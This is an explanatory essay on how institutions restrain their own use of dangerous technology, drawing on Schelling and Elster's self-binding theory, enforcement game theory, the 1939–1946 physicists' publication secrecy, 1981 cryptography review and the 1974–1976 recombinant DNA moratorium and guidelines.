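# How institutions limit their own use of a dangerous technology: cases from nuclear physics to AI

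## What it means for an institution to limit itself, and why it is hard

In the governance of technology, self-restraint is an institution's decision not to use, build or publish something that it could, or the rules it sets to hold itself to such decisions. Scientists have kept results out of journals, companies have held back products they had already built, and government agencies have disclosed secrets they could have exploited. Researchers who study these decisions, mostly in law, economics and political science, keep returning to the problem that an institution can usually undo a rule it made for itself, and tends to be most tempted to do so when the rule matters most.

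### Three forms

In the simplest case, an institution limits its own use of a capability. Magill (2009) argued in *Agency Self-Regulation* that US federal agencies do this routinely, narrowing their own discretion when no statute, court order or presidential command requires it. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice have issued guidelines on how they will use their powers over mergers. The Federal Communications Commission, which also reviews some mergers, had issued nothing similar when Magill wrote. An agency may limit itself to control its own staff, to persuade outsiders to rely on it, or to protect a policy from the next administration.

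Magill calls this self-regulation. Most writers on industry reserve that term for a different arrangement, in which an industry or profession writes rules and enforces them on its own members, and that is what it means from here on. Lawyers, accountants, American stockbrokers and the operators of American nuclear power stations all work under such arrangements.

A regulator can also delegate authority to the firms it regulates, so that a company's own employees exercise the regulator's legal power to approve or inspect. The rule is still legally binding, but the person who applies it is paid by the company that wants the approval.

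### Ulysses and the problem of the revocable promise

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders while the song lasts. The political theorist Jon Elster and the economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of self-binding around such cases. Self-binding means acting now to make it difficult or impossible to break one's own rule later.

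Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* lists ways people limit themselves: they remove an option, penalize it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. Institutions have equivalents for all of these. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to do so.

A bare promise is a weak limit. Schelling (1982) points out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that a promise needs an addressee, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who promises himself never to smoke again holds both roles, so he can let himself off whenever he wants a cigarette. Under American law, similarly, a man who checks into a weight-loss camp cannot legally bind the managers to keep him there once he asks to leave. He can bind himself by enlisting in the army, though, because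 the army has its own interest in holding him to the contract.

A company policy that the board can amend at its next meeting is close to the smoker's promise. It may still have some force, since customers, employees and journalists may make a reversal embarrassing. But however solemn its wording, the policy is only as strong as the consequences of revoking it. The agencies Magill describes can bind themselves more firmly than most companies can, because under certain conditions courts will hold an agency to a rule it adopted voluntarily.

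Bringing in a third party helps only if that party stays firm. Schelling's 1956 essay describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that he will walk away. But the seller can find the person who holds the bet and offer a small sum to cancel it. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that finding and paying them all would cost the seller too much. Similarly, how firmly a rule binds an institution depends on how many independent people would have to agree before the institution could escape it.

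Elster came to doubt how much of this applies to politics. In earlier work he had treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The historian Jens Arup Seip held that political actors try to tie other people's hands and never their own. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he noted that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A rule that an institution's current directors adopt will likewise mostly constrain their successors, their staff and, if they can manage it, their competitors.

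Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an article that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the crew should know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one who later demands to be released. When a new management repeals an old safety rule, it may be giving in to temptation, or it may have learned that the danger was smaller than its predecessors feared. A rule that nobody could change would be a bad one in the second case. Legislatures partly address this problem by requiring delay, such as reading a bill twice, but Schelling observed that delay stops only impulses that fade before the waiting period ends.

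### Two rivals

So far the temptation has come from inside. Competition adds to it, and a small example shows by how much. Two laboratories can each hold back a dangerous technology or rush ahead with it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. One laboratory's payoffs look like this:

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
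|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |

A laboratory scores 1 more by rushing in either column, so each does better by rushing whatever it expects the other to do. Both rush and end with 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling used a game with the same structure to explain why an agreement needs an enforceable promise whenever it leaves either side with an incentive to cheat.

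Now suppose that the two laboratories agree to hold back, that an inspector catches a breach with probability *q*, and that a laboratory caught rushing receives a penalty *F*. The average penalty for rushing is then *qF*. If the rival holds back, a laboratory gets 4 − *qF* by rushing and 3 by holding back. If the rival rushes, it gets 1 − *qF* by rushing and 0 by holding back. Holding back is better in both cases when *qF* is greater than 1.

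If inspectors catch a quarter of all breaches (*q* = 0.25), the penalty must exceed 4; if they catch half, it must exceed 2, and if they catch one in a hundred, it must exceed 100. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspection, and vice versa.

Schelling (1980), discussing disarmament, wrote that enforcement needs both an authority that can punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Even the most severe penalty has no effect if nobody can detect a breach, and neither does perfect detection if nobody can punish one. Better detection can make up for a smaller penalty, but even certain detection fails if the penalty is no larger than the gain from the breach. Schelling made the same point about commitments in general, writing that if the penalty for breaking one is smaller than the gain, its maker has only arranged a loss for himself.

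Penalties are also limited in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the most it can be made to pay is 5, the chance of detection has to be above 0.2, and writing a harsher penalty into the rules will not make up for fewer inspections. The penalty needed also rises with the gain from rushing. If a lone rusher stood to get 10 instead of 4, the temptation to break a working agreement would be 7, and with *q* = 0.25 the penalty would have to exceed 28. An arrangement that held while a technology was a curiosity can therefore fail once the technology becomes valuable, even if the rule and the people stay the same.

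The penalty can be something other than a fine. Schelling noted that parties who deal with each other repeatedly may keep their promises because cheating once would lose them many future agreements. This is probably the most common *F* among scientists and firms in a settled industry. It is weaker where one side believes that winning once would end the contest, and it still works only if somebody notices the breach.

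### Free riders, governments and people who know too much

Groups of more than two parties also face the problem of free riders, members who enjoy the reputation or safety that others pay for without contributing. Suppose ten firms share a reputation. Each can spend 2 on safety, and each firm that does so raises the standing of all ten by 0.5 apiece. If every firm pays, each gains 5 and spends 2, for a net gain of 3. A firm that quietly stops paying still gains 4.5 from the other nine and spends nothing. Outsiders who cannot tell the firms apart have no way to punish it. Defectors are easier to spot in small industries, where members can watch each other.

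Governments often apply the pressure that members of an industry association will not put on each other. The threat of state regulation if the industry does not restrain itself can make a lax association strict. But the threat is flawed as a penalty because new legislation applies to careful and careless firms alike, so the firm that provoked it bears only its own share of the burden.

The usual argument for letting an industry police itself is that insiders know the hazards best. They know where the plant is fragile and what a strange reading means, and they can inspect more cheaply than a civil servant who has to learn the business first. The objection is that they also profit from underrating the hazards. Van Koten accepts both points in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (2018), citing models in which industry bodies have reason to set lax standards and cover up violations they have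 found.

Van Koten's own work on the threat of state regulation starts from a 2005 model by Peter DeMarzo and colleagues. In the model, an agent invests a client's money, and only the agent sees the return. Unless someone inspects, he can report a lower return and keep the difference. The industry body wants few inspections because it cares about the agents, while the government wants more to protect the clients, although its inspections cost more. If the industry body moves first and the government can see how much it actually inspects, the government will make up any shortfall. To prevent this, the industry body inspects thoroughly, and the government does not inspect at all. The 2016 experiment *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested this prediction, and by van Koten's account the results supported it.

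Van Koten then changed one assumption, so that the government at first sees only what the industry body announces and learns later what it did. The body now gains by announcing strict inspections and carrying out fewer. In equilibrium it carries out none and leaves them all to the government. Laboratory experiments with human subjects supported this result too. The model is about financial fraud, and nuclear safety or virology may well differ in ways that matter. Still, van Koten's remedy is modest and easy to apply in other fields. The government need not redo the inspections, but someone outside the industry has to verify that it does what it announced, and punish it if it does not.

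An overseer can be captured, meaning that it drifts towards serving those it oversees. This can happen without bribery. A regulator that lacks technical knowledge has to get it from the firms, hires people who used to work for them, and may come to see the hazards as they do. Keeping its distance from the firms reduces this risk but leaves the regulator less well informed. Delegated authority is the opposite extreme, in which the company's own experts make the decision to make up for the regulator's lack of expertise.

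### Five questions

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any real arrangement, whether it is a physicists' pact, a trade association's code or an AI company's published pledge.

1. Who can say no? A refusal counts for most when it comes from someone who does not gain by going ahead and whom the others cannot easily overrule, replace or talk round.
2. What triggers the refusal? Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, rather than to intentions or to limits that call for judgement. When a limit is vague and the moment comes, both sides have an interest in deciding that nobody has crossed it.
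3. Who checks? The answer largely fixes *q*. It includes whether the checker sees what the institution does or only what it reports.
4. What does a breach cost, and who pays? This is *F*. Small penalties for early steps may be more believable than one enormous penalty at the end, which everyone can see the enforcer would hate to impose.
5. How can the rule change? If its maker can drop it overnight, it is close to a promise to oneself. If nobody can change it, it will outlive the facts that justified it.

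### Where the cases come from

Historical examples are few, and the same ones recur. For *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it concerned a technology, and whether the harm fell on third parties. Loke kept six, several of them from biotechnology, and describes the scores as highly subjective.

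Loke also looked for what made such efforts more likely. Usually, a recent event had made the risk vivid, the field was small, and journals or large customers could shut out people who would not cooperate. Respected scientists publicly supported the efforts. Most of the groups faced the threat of state regulation, though apparently the physicists of 1939 did not, and governments usually made the private rules official afterwards. Because there were only six cases, these patterns are at best hints about causes.

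The two efforts Loke judged most successful, the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939–1940 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, were also the two best known. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, because fame determines which cases people study. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Such lists omit pacts that collapsed before anyone wrote about them and laboratories that quietly declined to run an experiment.

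The nine cases below include both of the famous ones. The other seven cover disputed restrictions on publication, secret government decisions, industry codes of very different strictness, a regulator that delegates, and AI companies whose rules are still changing. In all nine, an institution could have gone ahead, much of the possible harm would have fallen on outsiders, and enough of the record is public to apply the five questions. Cases chosen this way are useful for comparing how particular rules worked and at which of the five points they failed, but they cannot show how often self-restraint succeeds.

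## Nuclear physicists who withheld their results, 1939–1946

The oldest of the nine cases began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York to escape the coming war and had no job or laboratory. In January 1939 he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. He reasoned that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject before German scientists could learn from them.

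Szilard had been making this argument for years. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a 1935 letter in which he proposed sharing dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and secrecy was alien to science. The historian Alex Wellerstein said in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) that nobody had good reason to think the idea would work before fission was discovered, and that people who took Szilard for something of a crank may have been right at the time. By 1939 the discovery of fission had given him a real basis for concern, but he still had little standing to ask other physicists to withhold their results.

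### The pact that Paris refused

In New York, Enrico Fermi's agreement mattered most. He had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, and his first answer was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and called that remote, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it may kill you. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would.

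On 2 February Szilard sent a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a fission group in Paris. He warned that bombs might be possible and said a cable would follow if the New York physicists agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

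The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. When Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for keeping the results secret, Fermi disagreed but said he would go along with the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers. Then he heard about the French report and thought there was nothing left to keep secret.

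Szilard thought there was plenty left to withhold. The French had not yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which would largely decide whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought the pact could work without an authority to enforce it. Members would send each other their manuscripts, and any laboratory that kept publishing would be excluded from the exchange. This exclusion would have served as the penalty *F* in the two-laboratory game. But it could deter the French only if the other members had results that the French lacked, and in March 1939 the French were at least level with Columbia.

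Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, sent the formal offer to his friend Halban by telegram on 31 March. Under the plan, physicists would submit papers to journals as usual to establish the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts but agreed to go along. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold its future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined.

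The French refused, for reasons Weart reconstructed partly from what they later remembered. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues could hardly imagine that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and if others published first, they might lose the money to develop it. They also doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of Germany. An American press release had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had beaten them to their discovery, so they believed the secret was already out. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot-Curie answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

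Fermi and Szilard had left the dispute to George Pegram, a senior physicist and dean at Columbia, who now decided to publish. According to Szilard, a misunderstanding contributed to the decision. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and assumed they had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy. The pact was so informal that even its members could not tell a breach from a permitted exchange of results.

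On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the response in Germany and Britain. Two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office on 24 April to suggest a nuclear explosive. A letter from a Göttingen physicist prompted a conference on 29 April, which decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. British ministers were trying to secure Belgian uranium by 26 April. Withholding the estimate would have delayed all this, but perhaps not for long. German chemists had discovered fission, and in June Siegfried Flügge, at a Berlin institute, published a review that discussed the possibility of a violent explosion.

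### Holding papers one at a time

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee, under Lyman Briggs, to take charge of secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer replied that the scientists might censor themselves.

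By then Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, which calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He used it as leverage, planning to publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Albert Einstein told the White House about the manuscript. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

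Another withheld result concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite suitable. When Szilard suggested keeping the absorption figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had released the 1939 papers, had changed his mind. He asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi did.

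### Breit's committee

On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced element 93, now called neptunium. Producing it was the first step in the process that Turner had predicted, though they had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists who had seen the connection, some of them from Britain, protested the letter's publication.

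Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed a censorship committee. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Both dates are before the element 93 letter, so the protests did not prompt the proposal, though they and the fall of France in the same weeks probably helped Breit win people over. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

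An editor who doubted whether to print a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the parent committee. Breit mailed it to the members of his uranium subcommittee, who included Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor their decision. Papers they judged harmless went to print, and the others circulated among a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the held papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

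Only the author or the editor could hold back a paper, because the subcommittee's advice had no legal force. Even so, Smyth reported complete cooperation. The parent committee covered every field of military interest, and within a year 237 journals had agreed to take part, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

The 1939 pact had needed the consent of every laboratory that could do the experiments, but Breit needed only the editors' cooperation. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so an author who wanted to defy the committee would have had to find another journal at a time when most American physicists thought the danger was real. The reviewers were colleagues who understood the work, but they were also competitors reading other people's unpublished results, which might have caused a good deal of trouble in a calmer year.

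Breit later told Weart (*Gregory Breit*, 1975) that some colleagues had been sceptical, that he trusted his reviewers without official clearance, and that he left out Szilard, who had campaigned longest for the review, because of prejudice against him. Weart's article describes the procedure as entirely the work of physicists, with no government participation. This slightly overstates the case, since Briggs, who sat on the subcommittee, ran a federal agency, but no official could order an author to keep quiet.

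How much the committee achieved by itself is harder to judge. Smyth noted that most American physicists soon joined war projects, after which the committee received almost no papers.

The physicists who withheld their papers kept their priority. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that Tate prepared for release in March 1946. Many appeared in the April issue of the *Physical Review*, including the first report of plutonium, Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues' *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (1946). It was printed with a note that the journal had received it on 28 January 1941 and that the authors had withheld it voluntarily. Seaborg and McMillan waited five years for public credit, and they shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

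### What the silence hid and what it gave away

Weart writes that if Fermi had published the graphite figure, the course of the war might conceivably have been different. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it absorbs too many. German physicists then turned to heavy water, which was so scarce that they never had enough. *Piles of piles* (2020) also gives the standard account, in which Bothe's error made the Germans drop graphite as a moderator.

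*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) argues that Bothe was right that German graphite was impractical for a reactor, although he and Fermi both used a wrong value for the way carbon scatters neutrons, so neither man's result is reliable as it stands. If so, Fermi's silence did not leave the Germans with a false belief about the graphite they had. It may still have kept them from learning that better graphite was worth making, but that is a smaller effect. The silence also disadvantaged British physicists, who thought carbon an unlikely choice because they had followed French colleagues who had escaped to England and favoured heavy water. Whatever the graphite decision achieved, Breit's committee was not responsible for it, because Pegram had made his request before the committee began work.

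Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, was serving as a lieutenant in 1942 when he got hold of recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

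He was right, but Stalin had other sources. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* reports that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that its reports raised the Kremlin's interest in nuclear science. Archivists summarising a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project, attribute Stalin's first small programme, in late 1942 and early 1943, to both intelligence and pressure from his scientists. Flerov came back from the front only in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His letter probably helped, but it is unlikely to have started the Soviet bomb project on its own.

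People outside physics could also tell that something was going on. TIME magazine reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Flerov noticed which subject had vanished. When a whole field stops publishing at once, outsiders learn that the field matters. Breit's reviewers did let some innocuous papers through, which would have made the gap less obvious, but once physicists had left for war work, there were few papers of any kind to print.

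### From a favour to a federal crime

Wellerstein told Grace that individual authors censored themselves at first, then the journals did it for them, then civilian government agencies took over, and by 1943 the Army was in charge. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

For a few months in 1946 they seemed to be right. In February seven leading scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, signed a statement recommending the release of wartime research. Tate asked Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee, whether he could print his 18 papers. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author and that neither the author nor the editor was legally obliged to consult anyone, although a prudent editor would take advice.

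President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, less than four months after that reply. The Act created a legal category called restricted data. It covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fissionable material or using that material for power, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", a phrase not in the Act, because it is secret from the moment of its creation. The Act is usually read as covering even the work of private scientists who have never worked for the government. It set death as the maximum penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to harm the United States.

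Loke treats the 1946 rule as a case of government making a private arrangement official. The Act did cover the same subject matter, but it reversed the procedure. Breit's system let physicists publish unless reviewers objected and the author or editor chose to listen, while the Act barred anyone from publishing until a federal commission agreed. The private arrangement would have lapsed whenever its members lost interest, but only Congress could repeal the Act.

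The lawmakers faced a real difficulty, because physicists could deduce secrets from published information. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes physicists in Pennsylvania who held seminars after the war, started from Smyth's published account and worked out much that he had left unsaid. In early 1946 they compiled their notes into a book. A rule against leaking government documents would not have applied to them. A rule that makes information secret from birth would, but it also forbids people to publish their own deductions. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* questions whether the information had really been secret if Morland could work it out. The government eventually dropped the case, so no higher court ever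 ruled on whether the principle is constitutional.

### Cryptography in 1981

A later attempt at voluntary review was designed much like Breit's but was far less successful. In the late 1970s university researchers began to publish on cryptography. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had been almost alone in studying the subject. The agency's director warned that open publication could damage national security. The American Council on Education then convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members from universities, professional societies and the NSA. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to make changes or not to publish, and an advisory committee would review disputes. Authors and journals were free to ignore these requests.

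George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was the only member to dissent. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, then lifted it after protests. Davida argued that restraints would harm research in computer science and mathematics, and that businesses and private citizens needed good encryption to protect their data. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. Some authors did send in their papers for review, but most of the field continued to publish without it.

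The physicists of 1940, many of them refugees from Hitler, feared the same enemy as the government did. Cryptographers in 1981 shared no such enemy with the NSA, which was asking them to hold back in peacetime, as those who proposed redacting bird flu papers later did. The cryptographers also had reason to distrust the NSA as a reviewer. Its job was to read other people's messages, so an author whose method it wanted to suppress could suspect that the method was just too hard to break. A physicist whose paper Breit held could at least expect other specialists to read it, but the NSA offered cryptographers nothing comparable in return.

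Encryption researchers also had a commercial reason to publish. There was no market for reactors in 1940, but by the early 1980s banks and computer companies wanted encryption, and researchers were founding firms to sell it. Customers had little reason to trust a cipher that outside experts had no chance to attack.

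## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, whereas Breit's committee and the NSA had asked researchers to withhold results they already had. Within two years the US government had turned the biologists' pause into a detailed set of rules.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium, outside any living cell. They then put the joined molecule into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies.

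The concern began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. He intended to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and might then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object after Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course there. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the step involving *E. coli*.

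One scientist could decide whether such experiments went ahead only while few laboratories could do them. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA cut the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. After Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

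### The Berg letter

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called for a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined kind of work. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found a way to keep the new molecules from spreading:

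- Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or an antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or a combination of resistances unknown in nature.
- Type 2: linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also urged colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that nobody had demonstrated the potential risk.

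Researchers seem to have observed the pause. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, knew of no violations, and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that everyone had complied. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. Another voluntary agreement from the same years was less well kept. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, would share some hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it.

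Several things made the moratorium easier to keep than Szilard's pact of 1939. Szilard was an outsider asking the leading laboratories to hold back, whereas Boyer, Cohen and others among the eleven signatories were already splicing genes and would have been among the first to do the deferred experiments. Scientists could continue much of their other gene splicing and still publish whatever they found. The planned meeting was only seven months away, so nobody would lose much of a lead by waiting. NIH paid for much of the research in America and some in Europe, and few laboratories probably wanted to explain a breach to their main funder.

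Some scientists went further than the letter asked. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun and arguing for tighter limits. Others resented the letter. *Nature* dropped a word when it reprinted the text, which then seemed to ban research that the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson had been doing for years. He complained to the journal that the statement was pompous.

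### The meeting at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the final list of about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. A few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. The organisers also invited several lawyers and 16 journalists, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

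The agenda covered whether the experiments might make people ill or damage the environment, and how to prevent such harm. It left out biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and commercial use. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the organisers deliberately omitted the ethical and legal questions, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications still seemed speculative. Berg later gave much the same answer to critics who asked about weapons.

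That answer is less convincing for commercial use. Stanford had applied in November 1974 for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) treats commercialisation and public health as among the pivotal controversies that gene cloning raised in the 1970s.

The participants struggled to agree even on safety. A working group on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions, and Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted to end the pause without such restrictions, and Maxine Singer of NIH asked him what had changed in six months.

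Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, helped the participants make progress by promoting biological containment, the use of bacteria, plasmids and viruses too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. Some participants stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning. The next evening the lawyers talked about liability for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun.

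The organising committee drafted a statement overnight. On the last morning, an overwhelming majority voted by show of hands to resume work with safeguards. Shortly after noon, only four or five people opposed the statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required little more than laboratory coats, plugged pipettes and a ban on eating and smoking, while high-risk work required air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. Because the first risk estimates would be partly guesswork, the statement recommended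 starting with strict precautions and changing them as evidence came in. It still asked scientists to defer some experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous organisms or with toxin genes.

Under the 1974 letter, scientists who wanted to go ahead with the experiments it covered could only wait or defy it. The Asilomar rule often let them proceed if they built a safer laboratory or switched to a weaker strain of bacteria. Within a day of the vote, the new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

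### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The committee took until December 1975 to agree on permanent rules. Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH that year, then insisted on a public hearing. He later wrote that by the spring of 1976 scientists were beginning to disregard the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

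*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how the guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added increasingly strict procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and lower air pressure to keep organisms from drifting out. P4 meant an isolated, specially built facility, and few existed.

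Biological containment had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 combined K-12, a standard laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut, with ordinary plasmids or viruses. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium, the plasmid or virus, or both, until no more than one in 100 million bacteria could maintain the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including primates or humans.

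Singer estimated that a laboratory accident might release a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escaped and one in 100 million could preserve the DNA, as the EK2 standard allowed, the expected result would be roughly one survivor for every 100,000 such accidents. This assumes that the bacteria survive as poorly in a sewer or a gut as they do in the test, which EK3 was meant to confirm.

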